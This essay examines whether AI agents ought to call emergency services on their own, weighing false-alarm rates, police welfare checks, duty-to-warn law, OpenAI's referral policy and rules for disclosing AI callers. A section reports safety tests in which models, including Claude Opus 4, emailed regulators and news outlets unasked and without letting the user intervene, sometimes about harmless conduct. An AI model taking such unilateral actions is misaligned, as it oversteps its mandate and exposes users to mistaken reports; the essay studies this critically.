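Most people think that someone who sees a stranger collapse should at least call an ambulance. The argument for unprompted calls extends this belief to AI agents. It has four premises: that the agent can detect grave danger, that a call would help, that nobody else will call in time, and that the person would want the call or has no right to refuse it.

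The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can save a drowning child ought to do so if the only harm is muddy clothes. When an AI agent calls for help, the burden falls on the user, the responders and anyone else waiting for an ambulance, rather than on the agent. The agent's maker also sets a rule for millions of conversations at once, unlike a bystander who decides about one person in plain view.

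Three cases test the argument in different ways. A man who lives alone tells his agent that his right arm has gone numb and his words are coming out wrong, then stops replying. A woman writes that she is going to kill herself. A third user writes that he will shoot his former manager.

### Recognizing danger in a conversation

The man with the numb arm is the easiest case. He has described well-known signs of a stroke, and a stroke can take away speech, which could explain his silence. But he may also have stopped typing because he is on the phone with 911 or his battery died.

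The woman's message could be a plan, a line from her novel or a long-held feeling she doesn't intend to act on. The threat is even harder to interpret, since plenty of people say they could kill their boss. Long conversations add another difficulty. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can weaken as they go on, and people in distress may well talk for hours.

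Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with an assistant, and 100 of them involve imminent danger. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, only about 8% of alarms would be real.

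The agent could ask users whether they are in danger before calling. Of the 90 people in danger, 40 might say yes, 30 might not answer and 20 might deny it. Of the 10,000 others, 100 might say yes, perhaps as a joke, 2,000 might have already closed the app and 7,900 might say they are fine. The company could also get trained staff to read the flagged conversations. They might pass on 90% of the real emergencies they see and 1% of the false alarms.

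| Rule for calling | Calls about real emergencies | False calls | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call on every flag | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Call only if the user says yes | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Call if the user says yes or doesn't answer | 70 | 2,100 | 3% |
| A person reviews every flag | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Ask first, then review each yes or silence | 63 | 21 | 75% |

The result depends heavily on what the agent does when the user doesn't reply. An agent that calls only after the user says yes won't call for the man with the stroke if he can't type. If it also calls when it gets no reply, it makes 2,100 false calls a day, nearly all about people who put their phones down.

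Human review performs well in this calculation, but it is slow and expensive. At five minutes a conversation, reading all 10,090 daily flags would take about 840 hours, or more than a hundred full shifts. Asking first reduces the number of flags to 2,170. The table also relies on the generous assumption that reviewers can spot the detector's mistakes. A joke that software wrongly flags as a suicide note may also look like one to a reviewer who doesn't know the writer.

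Choosing which users to monitor can matter as much as improving the detector. Suppose 10,000 of the daily conversations come from people who signed up because they have epilepsy or heart disease, and ten of those conversations involve an emergency. The same detector would give nine true alarms and about ten false ones, so nearly half the alarms would be real even before anyone asked a question to check.

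### What a call would achieve

It is fairly clear that the agent should call for help in the stroke case. Doctors can generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and brain tissue keeps dying in the meantime. If the agent has the right address, calling an ambulance is very likely to do more good than harm.

If the woman has already taken pills, an ambulance could save her life too. If she hasn't, the call may bring armed police to her door, because in much of the United States officers carry out welfare checks, visits to see whether someone is safe. In rare cases, officers kill the person they came to check on. In October 2019, a man in Fort Worth, Texas, called the police non-emergency line because his neighbor's front door was open late at night. An officer searching outside the house shot and killed the neighbor, Atatiana Jefferson,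 through a window, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. This happened even though the caller had seen the open door himself and had chosen the less urgent number, and an AI agent that had read only one message would have less evidence than he did.

The 988 suicide and crisis line has said that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to the involvement of emergency services. This figure applies only loosely to users of AI agents, because people who call 988 have already decided to talk to someone. Still, it suggests that an agent that called 911 whenever a user mentioned suicide would send police far more often than trained crisis counselors think wise.

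Police could question the man who threatened his manager, warn the manager or, in some states, ask a judge to let them take away the man's guns. They could also decide that a sentence typed to a chatbot isn't enough to act on. A call about a threat is most useful when it includes a name, a place and a time, but the agent may not know any of these.

### Who else could call, and how soon

An agent can check whether someone else is able to help. It could make the man's phone ring loudly, or message his sister, who lives nearby and has a key. She can find out within minutes whether he is ill or asleep, but waiting for her reply delays the ambulance. If he has described a stroke and she doesn't reply, the agent has quite strong reason to think that nobody else will call.

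The woman can still type, so she can probably also call, and the agent can help her do it. A threat often leaves more time to act. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

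Nobody outside OpenAI may well have read those conversations, so nobody else could have reported them. But people also had eight months to study the account and decide whether to report it, which was ample time. The case supports having a good way for companies to report to police, but it gives little support to software that calls on its own within seconds.

### Whether the person would want the call

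In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that you may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Doctors similarly presume that unconscious patients would want treatment. That presumption fits the man with the stroke well. Mill's condition about time also matters, because an agent that can ask the user should ask before calling.

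Suppose, though, that the man typed "no ambulance, I can't afford it" before he went quiet. Competent adults may refuse treatment even when the refusal will kill them. But he may not have realized he was having a stroke, and a stroke can impair judgment. The agent should tell him plainly what the symptoms suggest and what harm a delay could do. If he understands that and still refuses, the agent should respect his refusal. If he falls silent before replying, his message shows only that he was worried about the bill, and he would probably rather live than avoid it.

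People disagree more about whether an agent should call for help when someone is suicidal. Many suicidal crises are short, and most people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. That is a good reason to override a stated wish when the danger is immediate, and American states allow doctors or police to hold people briefly for this purpose. It does little to justify sending officers to someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and wanted to talk about them. That person could lose a job or a custody case because of a mistaken visit.

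The man who threatens his manager has no right to refuse help on the manager's behalf, so the agent doesn't need his consent to call. He still has a strong interest in not facing the police over a joke or a short story. Whether the agent should call in this third case therefore depends almost entirely on how well it can tell a real threat from a joke or a story, which is the weakest part of the argument for calling.

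### Rescue and professional duties to warn

Under American common law, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger. Courts make exceptions for people who caused the danger, have a special relationship with the victim or have already begun to help. A few states do require bystanders to help. Vermont can fine a person up to $100 for knowingly leaving someone in grave physical danger when help would have been safe and easy to give. Minnesota has a similar law for people at the scene of an emergency, and calling the police or medical staff can satisfy it. In Germany and France, failing to help is a crime that can carry a prison sentence.

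These laws apply to people, so they don't cover an AI agent. They could cover an employee who reviews a flagged conversation, although a law about people at the scene is a poor fit for someone working far away. Human review therefore has a legal side effect, because a particular person now knows that a user may be dying, when previously the company only had a record on a server.

Therapists have a stronger duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he meant to. Campus police had detained him briefly, but nobody had warned her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. California now limits this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim,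 and a therapist can meet it by trying to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

A user may tell an AI agent as much as a patient tells a therapist. But the Tarasoff duty depends on the therapist's relationship with the patient. The therapist has taken on the patient, is trained to judge danger and can often arrange treatment. None of this is true of a company that runs a general assistant and most of its users. The company does have some information a therapist wouldn't. An agent with access to the man's contacts, for example, may have the manager's phone number.

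The Tumbler Ridge cases may settle part of the question. Victims and families sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it was negligent in not reporting the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia also sued in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). According to Sharma (2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), no court had ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

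OpenAI denies that it has the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. The company also told a Florida court that it had no duty to warn before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, it also argues that British Columbia is the right place for a trial. If the judge agrees, a Canadian court may decide the suits, and *Tarasoff*, the California case that established the psychotherapist's duty, would matter less.

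Even a clear win for the families would not establish that software must call the police by itself, because their case concerns a company whose staff had seen the account and chosen not to report it. A company that lets its agent make such calls could also face claims over mistaken ones under negligence law and the robocall rules.

### Privacy and people who stop confiding

An agent that calls for help without being asked tells strangers something the user told only the agent. The dispatcher writes it down, the police may keep the record, and the neighbors see the patrol car. Even a company whose agent never calls anyone can't promise complete secrecy. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

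Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, sets the duty to report threats against the duty to protect users' confidentiality. If reporting makes dangerous people stop talking, it may not protect anyone, and the two duties conflict less than they seem to. Therapists objected to *Tarasoff* for this reason. In a 2014 paper comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by 5%. A possible reason is that patients hid their violent thoughts, so therapists couldn't treat them.

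That is one statistical estimate about a different relationship. People may confide more readily in software than in a therapist, or may leave it faster because switching to another chatbot is easy. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an example of a user leaving from the Tumbler Ridge filings. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After a run of such answers, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90%. OpenAI gives this account in its own defense, but it also shows how easily a user can leave for a product that asks fewer questions and reports to nobody.

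Makers of AI agents do better to tell users in advance what will trigger a call and whom the agent will contact. Some people will then hold back, but others may sign up because they want the protection. Keeping the policy secret would stop people from holding back only until the first surprise police visit made the news.

### A former dispatcher's four alternatives

In an article for Police1, a news site for police officers, a former 911 dispatcher argues on practical grounds against having chatbots quietly dial 911. A chat service may not know where the user is or which 911 center covers that place, and the center can't call back a user who signed up with a throwaway email address. An algorithm could also mistake song lyrics for a suicide note and send police to someone's house. The article proposes four other designs, each of which addresses some of these problems.

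One option is a safety profile that the user sets up in advance, giving a verified phone number, a home address and emergency contacts, and agreeing to share location in a crisis. When the software sees signs of danger, it asks permission to connect the user to a counselor or to emergency services, then passes on those details with a short summary. This would help the woman, and it improves the odds in the base-rate calculation, since people who enroll probably run higher risks than average. But the software still needs the user's permission during the crisis. To help the man with the stroke, the profile would also need an instruction he gave while well, such as "if I describe stroke symptoms and don't answer for two minutes, call 911".

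In another design, the chatbot offers a live crisis counselor, who gets a summary and decides whether to keep talking, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. If the counselor calls 911, the center hears from a person who can explain the situation. This design fits the suicide case best, because it replaces a yes-or-no decision about police with a conversation. For a stroke, the counselor can do little except call 911. The design also requires enough counselors on duty overnight.

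The article's third idea is to send AI alerts through a separate data channel. Many regions are moving to next-generation 911, an internet-based network that can carry pictures and sensor readings as well as voice. A company could send a "third-party AI risk alert" with the source, time, location, contact details and a confidence score. The alert would appear on a screen without ringing anyone's phone, and each center would decide whether to accept such alerts and how urgently to treat them. The author thinks this is probably the safest way to involve AI.

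In the worked example, an accurate confidence score for a typical raw alert would be below 1%, and few supervisors would send an officer on that basis. The channel would be far more useful if the company reviewed the alerts first and sent only the 84 that remain after both the question and the review. Without that review, public employees would have to do the companies' sorting for them.

The simplest design is a set of buttons that appears in the chat when a conversation turns dangerous. One dials 911, one reaches a crisis line, and one shares the screen with a contact the user has chosen. The chatbot can remind the user to check the address and suggest what to say, then stay on screen during the call. If the button uses the phone's own dialer, the carrier treats the call like any other 911 call, and the chat company needs no emergency telephone system. The buttons don't help users who can't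 press them, but there seems to be no good reason to leave them out for everyone else.

The article doesn't deal with threats against other people. None of its designs would work with a hostile user who refused to cooperate, except perhaps the data channel, and even then a company might do better to call the police itself.

### OpenAI's policy before and after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI may tell the police about danger to others, but when the user is the one in danger, it tries to reach the user, a parent or a friend. ChatGPT does not call 911 in either case.

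Automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page from the law firm Edelson, quotes OpenAI's threshold for a police referral at the time as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Drawing on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, it says that roughly a dozen employees looked at the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it. So the account got plenty of human attention, but staff disagreed about where the threshold for a referral was.

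Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria some months before the letter, with help from mental health and police experts. The new criteria allow for a user who may be close to violence without having discussed a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under these criteria if it were discovered today.

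In the letter, OpenAI also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the police released her name. The company promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct contact for Canadian police. A looser threshold catches more people like her, but also more who would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company decides whether to notify the police about a conversation. Software flags the conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the more worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and mental health experts advise on the hard ones. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. This process resembles the last row of the table, except that nobody asks the user.

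OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is only about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many were mistakes. A first report on the safeguards is due in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't promised to include error rates for referrals.

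An earlier referral, made before July, shows why error rates matter. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, they could not tell whether the model had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. A referral should include both sides of the conversation.

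The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, again citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not notify the authorities, which the law did not require.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts to parents when a teenager with a linked account may harm themselves. A report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found that these alerts failed. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas. Missed alerts are dangerous in themselves because a parent who trusts the system may stop checking.

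Adults have had a similar option since May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case. If the team shares the concern, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in.

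This answers several of the objections. The user chose the feature and gets a warning, and a friend comes to the door instead of a police officer. But it may be too slow. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, and someone who has already overdosed may not have that long. The feature also covers only self-harm. The case for an unprompted call is strongest for the man with the stroke, but neither Trusted Contact nor the police referrals would bring anyone to him.

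### Models that contacted authorities unasked

An agent's makers may not fully control whether it makes unprompted calls. In tests, models with an email tool have sometimes written to authorities without being told to.

The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Testers deployed the model as an information assistant in a simulated drug company and gave it files about a fraudulent clinical trial. They instructed it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience. After a simulated user asked a simple and only loosely related question, the model investigated and emailed the US drug regulator and a government inspector general, copying in a financial regulator and a news organization. It signed the email "AI Assistant, Clinical Data Analyst". It did all of this in a single turn, so the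 user had no chance to step in.

Anthropic also searched 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. Opus 4 took such an action in 58 conversations (14%), and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 36. These counts cover bold actions of every kind, so the share involving authorities is smaller. Many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behavior, so the figures are weak evidence of how often these actions happen in ordinary use. Anthropic warned that a model's reports to authorities could misfire when its information is incomplete or misleading. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* describes the public reaction.

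*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* later tested models on various kinds of staged misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely across model families. Instructions to act morally raised the rates. Making the task more complex lowered them, as did giving the model more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An agent with a clear procedure for emergencies may therefore be less likely to improvise a call.

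Anthropic also found false alarms when it ran 14 models through 111 scenarios with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario described as harmless, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) suggests that makers can reduce such errors. In its optimized set-up, all but one of the tested models reported 75% to 97% of the misconduct scenarios, inside or outside the organization, and most reported none of the benign ones. But a test with a few hundred scenarios can't show whether a model's false-alarm rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, and the base-rate calculation depends on that difference.

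It is also unclear what leads a model to report a problem. *Why did my model do that* varied only the recipient of the disclosure in a staged case. The model wrote to the board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. The paper concluded that the recipient's financial stake mattered more than its power to fix the problem. In a medical emergency, a model that behaved this way might contact the patient's insurer before calling an ambulance.

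Some writers think the answer is to train models to report well. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could teach AI systems inside a company to investigate suspected misconduct and match their reports to the strength of the evidence. An agent that suspects workplace fraud has days to check its facts and often several people to consult, while one that suspects a stroke has minutes and a single user who isn't responding. The proposal's advice about honest reporting is therefore the main part that applies to medical emergencies.

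These tests all concerned misconduct, and the reports went by email. A medical emergency is different because the person in danger is usually the user and wants help. Results for one product also may not hold for another built on the same model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic noted that some of the models' responses to talk of suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that changing the instructions on claude.ai, its own chat site, had largely fixed the problem. A company that builds a telephone agent on the same model writes its own instructions, so it can't count on that fix. It would have to test whether its agent calls for help in staged strokes and whether it avoids calling in a very large number of harmless conversations.

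## Telling the call-taker that the caller is a machine

If an agent called 911 about the man with the numb arm, it would speak fluently, and the call-taker would probably assume that a person was with him. She would ask whether he was breathing, and the agent would not know. If she had known from the start that the caller was software, she could have asked something it could answer, such as when he sent his last message.

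An agent can disclose four things to the call-taker: that its voice is artificial, whom it speaks for, what it knows first-hand and what it only infers, and how to reach a human. Most laws on disclosure deal only with the artificial voice.

### What each part is for

Once the call-taker knows the voice is artificial, she won't ask the caller to open the door or start chest compressions. But she still doesn't know much about the call, because a synthetic voice could come from a burglar alarm, a swatter's software or a program that speaks for a woman lying on the floor beside her phone.

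An agent that says it is "calling for Tom Reed" suggests that Reed asked for the call. If the agent decided to call by itself, "calling about Tom Reed" is more accurate, and the call comes from the company that made the agent. A call-taker could reasonably treat the two calls differently, because if Reed has just asked for an ambulance, he was conscious a moment ago.

An agent usually knows first-hand only what the user typed or said, the time, and perhaps a reading from a phone or watch. "He is having a stroke" is therefore an inference, and the call-taker can judge better for herself if the agent reports the evidence: "He typed that his arm was numb and hasn't replied for two minutes." She also needs to know where the address came from, since it may be the phone's current location or one saved in an account that Reed set up three apartments ago.

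*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) gives another reason to report observations separately from conclusions. In a simulated welfare call, the caller was crying, and the researchers had told the voice AI systems to notice how the caller spoke. Every system still ended the call in all five runs. When a stronger instruction told them not to act on the words alone if the voice conflicted with them, only one system kept the line open, in one run. Yet with these instructions the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often. An agent might therefore correctly tell a call-taker that a woman is crying but wrongly add that she is fine.

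The most useful person to reach is the user, if he can talk, and then someone nearby with a key. An employee of the agent's maker can explain what the software did, but probably knows less about Reed than his sister does.

### An opening of nine seconds

For the stroke case, the agent of an imaginary company called Acme might open like this:

"This is Acme's AI, calling about Tom Reed. Home address 14 Elm Street, apartment 3. He reported a numb arm, then stopped replying."

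That takes a little over nine seconds at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace. It names the company, as the federal robocall rule probably requires when the agent itself decided to call. The call-taker can tell from "home address" that the agent is reading from a file and hasn't located Reed. The agent should then stop talking, because she will have questions. In its next turn it can give Reed's number, say that it can't see or hear him, and offer to connect his sister.

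The agent should say "This is Acme's AI" before it gives the address. This takes less than two seconds and keeps the call-taker from putting her first questions to it as if it were a witness at the scene. There is still a good case for starting with the address, since most call-takers ask for it first. The contact details can wait until she knows what has happened. If Reed can still talk, the agent should put him on the line right away.

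A clerk at a benefits office needs a different opening, because she will mainly want to know whom the agent represents and whether that person has allowed it to discuss the file.

### Google's automated emergency message

Google built a simple version of this in 2019. Its announcement, *With a tap on your phone, get help in an emergency*, describes a feature for people who can't talk because they are injured, are in danger or have a speech impairment. The user dials the emergency number and taps "Medical", "Fire" or "Police", and the phone reads out a message. The feature works without a data connection.

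Google's current help page, *Share your location during an emergency call*, says the operator hears that the voice service is automated, then what kind of help the user needs, then the location if the phone can detect it. The service covers the United States, Britain and Australia, and works only in the country where the user's SIM card is registered. According to GearBrain's *Google Pixel will call emergency operators even if callers can’t speak*, the message also warns the operator that the caller may be unable to speak or hear. 9to5Google reports that the user can see on screen what the operator is hearing, and can cancel the voice at any time and start talking.

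This message handles all four parts of disclosure well. It is identified as automated and is delivered on behalf of whoever is holding the phone. It involves almost no inference, because it is based on a button press and a location reading, and the human is already on the line. However, the location comes last. Google collected feedback from the National Emergency Number Association, a professional body for 911, but did not explain the order in its announcement.

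The feature is a good model for an AI agent's script, but much weaker evidence that call-takers would accept an agent. It relays a choice that a person made seconds earlier, while an agent composes its own report and can get more things wrong. Google's announcement also came before the launch, so it has no figures on how call-takers reacted. The word "automated" may not suit an agent, because it suggests a recording, and call-takers who think they are hearing a recording may not try asking questions.

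### American rules on disclosure

No American law in force clearly requires an AI agent to tell a 911 call-taker that it is a machine. The closest is a proposal the FCC made in August 2024, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*. It would define an AI-generated call, roughly, as an outbound call in which machine learning or other computation produces the voice or text. This definition covers AI agents that place calls but not software that answers them. Callers would have to disclose the use of AI to "the called party" at the beginning of each call. The proposal is mostly about consumers, but that phrase could include a public employee.

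The FCC also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice. They could call without getting consent, following the identification rules or proving a disability, as long as their calls contained no unsolicited advertising. The FCC assumed that these callers would be "present and communicating", so the exemption probably wouldn't cover an agent that phones alone on behalf of a deaf user. The powers the agency cited also concern calls to homes and mobile phones, which leaves out emergency lines. In the same document, the FCC raised the option of defining "artificial or prerecorded voice" to exclude assistive technology, which could cover calls to emergency lines too.

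Comments closed in October 2024, and the FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. In EPIC's *APA Comments*, consumer groups supported a spoken AI disclosure on some calls but called it unwarranted on many others. The agency has since leaned toward lighter rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that in October 2025 the FCC proposed changing the requirement that prerecorded calls give a telephone number. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reports that in December the chairman said the agency would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

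State laws mostly protect people whom a company's bot might fool. California's 2019 bot law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot online to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, "bot" there means an automated online account, a definition that fits a phone call poorly. Maine's law, the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), covers spoken conversation, but only in trade with a consumer. Utah's covers suppliers that use generative AI in consumer transactions, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* found that all 12 laws it reviewed require disclosure to the bot's users, and a call-taker is not the agent's user.

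California's AB 410 would have gone further by requiring disclosure from anyone whose bot communicates autonomously with another person, according to MultiState. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 and that it stalled in committee that August. The state instead enacted AB 1609, a narrower law on customer-service chatbots, on September 28, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes or offer an appointment. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care, and it gives a nurse who answers a call from an AI agent no similar right to speak to a person.

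One California law does protect whoever answers the phone. AB 2905, listed in Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), covers automatic dialing-announcing devices that use AI voices. Before the device starts, a live human voice must introduce the call, disclose the AI voice and ask for consent. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the consent as permission to play a prerecorded message, so the law probably doesn't cover an agent that holds a conversation. If it did, the man with the stroke would have to introduce the call himself, because the law requires a live human voice.

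Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires makers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that "people" includes professionals as well as consumers.

| Law | Duty | Does it protect a public employee who answers a call? | Status in December 2026 | Source |
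|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal | Callers disclose AI at the start of a call | Probably, as "the called party" | Proposed in 2024; apparently still pending | FCC |
| California bot law | No deceiving people with online bots to win a sale or vote | Only in a sale or election | In force | Public.Law |
| California AB 2905 | A live voice introduces an announcing device's AI voice | Yes, but it probably doesn't cover AI agents | In force | Taft |
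| California AB 1609 | Large businesses disclose customer-service chatbots | No, only customers | Signed; probably starts January 1, 2027 | GovBuddy |
| Utah | Suppliers disclose generative AI in transactions | No, only consumers | In force | MultiState |
| Maine | Businesses disclose chatbots that could pass as human | No, only consumers | In force | Maine Legislature |
| New Jersey | Bots that sell, advertise or seek political support disclose | Only if the bot is selling or campaigning | In force | Taft |
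| 12 companion-bot laws | Providers disclose AI to users | No, only users | Dates vary by state | Tech Policy Press |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers build disclosure into the system | Yes | Applies since August 2, 2026 | European Commission |

### What Europe expects an agent to say

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, even when the person it reaches represents an organization. On the telephone, it should say so in words at the beginning of the call. The FCC had asked whether a special tone might be enough, but the Commission considers a tone insufficient by itself. The agent must also disclose what it is if someone asks or seems confused about it.

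The guidelines warn against generic references to an "assistant", so Grok Bot's required statement that a virtual assistant is calling might not be enough in Europe. The word "virtual" helps, but many human secretaries who work remotely also call themselves virtual assistants.

These guidelines don't bind anyone. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they will apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. Article 50 itself is binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It can apply to an American company whose agent people use in Europe, but it doesn't help a call-taker in Ohio. Even in Europe, it requires only part of what an emergency call needs, because the agent doesn't have to distinguish what it knows from what it infers or offer a way to reach a human.

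The AI Act also puts stricter "high-risk" duties on AI systems that classify emergency calls or help dispatch responders. These duties apply to the makers of such systems and the services that use them to handle calls, so they don't cover an agent that places a call. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that an amendment this summer delayed the start of these duties to December 2, 2027.

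### What disclosure does to listeners

In the best-known telephone experiment, in 2019, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from human workers or from chatbots, some of which disclosed at the start that they were machines. Chatbots that did not disclose this sold as well as proficient workers. Disclosure cut purchases by over 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable.

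That result is a reason to worry about hang-ups, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to 911, because a call-taker has to find out whether someone needs help, whereas a customer loses nothing by refusing a loan. The call-taker may well be curt with an agent, but that does no harm if she gets the address. She would also be right to think an agent far from the patient knows less than a bystander.

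A newer experiment found no such effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat by text with a bot that argued for a political policy. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label along with the bot's aim and instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Revealing the aim and instructions as well cut the increase to 6.3 points.

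The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. A call-taker who hears a convincing voice may not have guessed that the caller is a machine, so the same label could affect her more. The study also provides no evidence about hang-ups, because participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation. The finding that people use information about what a system is trying to do does seem to apply to call-takers. For them, the closest equivalent is learning whether the user asked for the call or the agent decided to make it.

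Warnings about a system's conduct can also damage trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers warned some participants about an AI adviser's manipulative tactics. Those participants rated its ethics 0.85 standard deviations lower than the others did, a large difference, and its reliability 0.78 lower. Their intention to rely on its advice was 0.52 lower. General trust in AI also fell among participants who had received no warning, after they dealt with the manipulative agent and learned its true incentive. A call-taker who discovers that a "neighbor" was software may likewise be less willing to believe the next AI caller, even one that is honest from the start.

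None of these experiments tested professional emergency call-takers. A 911 center could run one fairly cheaply by playing its trainees the same simulated emergency with different openings, counting hang-ups and timing how long each trainee took to get a confirmed address.

### Callers who can't speak and callers in hiding

A woman who has lost her speech to motor neuron disease falls in her kitchen and calls 911 using a program that reads her typed words aloud in an artificial voice. Opening with "This is an AI" would be false, and it would hurt her by suggesting that nobody at the scene can answer questions. She could save a better opening, "I'm a person typing through a computer voice," which also explains the pauses while she types. Any disclosure rule for emergency calls should allow this wording. The European guidelines are consistent with this, since they apply to systems that themselves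 converse with people and don't cover output that a person passes on.

Some speech programs now expand a few typed words into full sentences. If a caller types "fall stairs leg" and the software says "I fell down the stairs and broke my leg", the AI has added the break. She may only have bruised her leg, or her husband may be the one who fell. In an emergency, these programs should read out the original words, or at least get her to confirm the sentence first.

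A woman hiding from an intruder has a different problem. The agent's disclosure travels down the line and needn't make any sound in the room, provided the app mutes the phone's speaker. The danger comes from the call-taker's reply, or from a callback that makes the phone ring. Her agent should therefore leave out the company's introduction at first, whatever the robocall rule says about naming the responsible party, and use the time for a warning:

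"This is an AI calling for a woman at 9 Oak Road. She's hiding from an intruder and can't speak. Don't call back."

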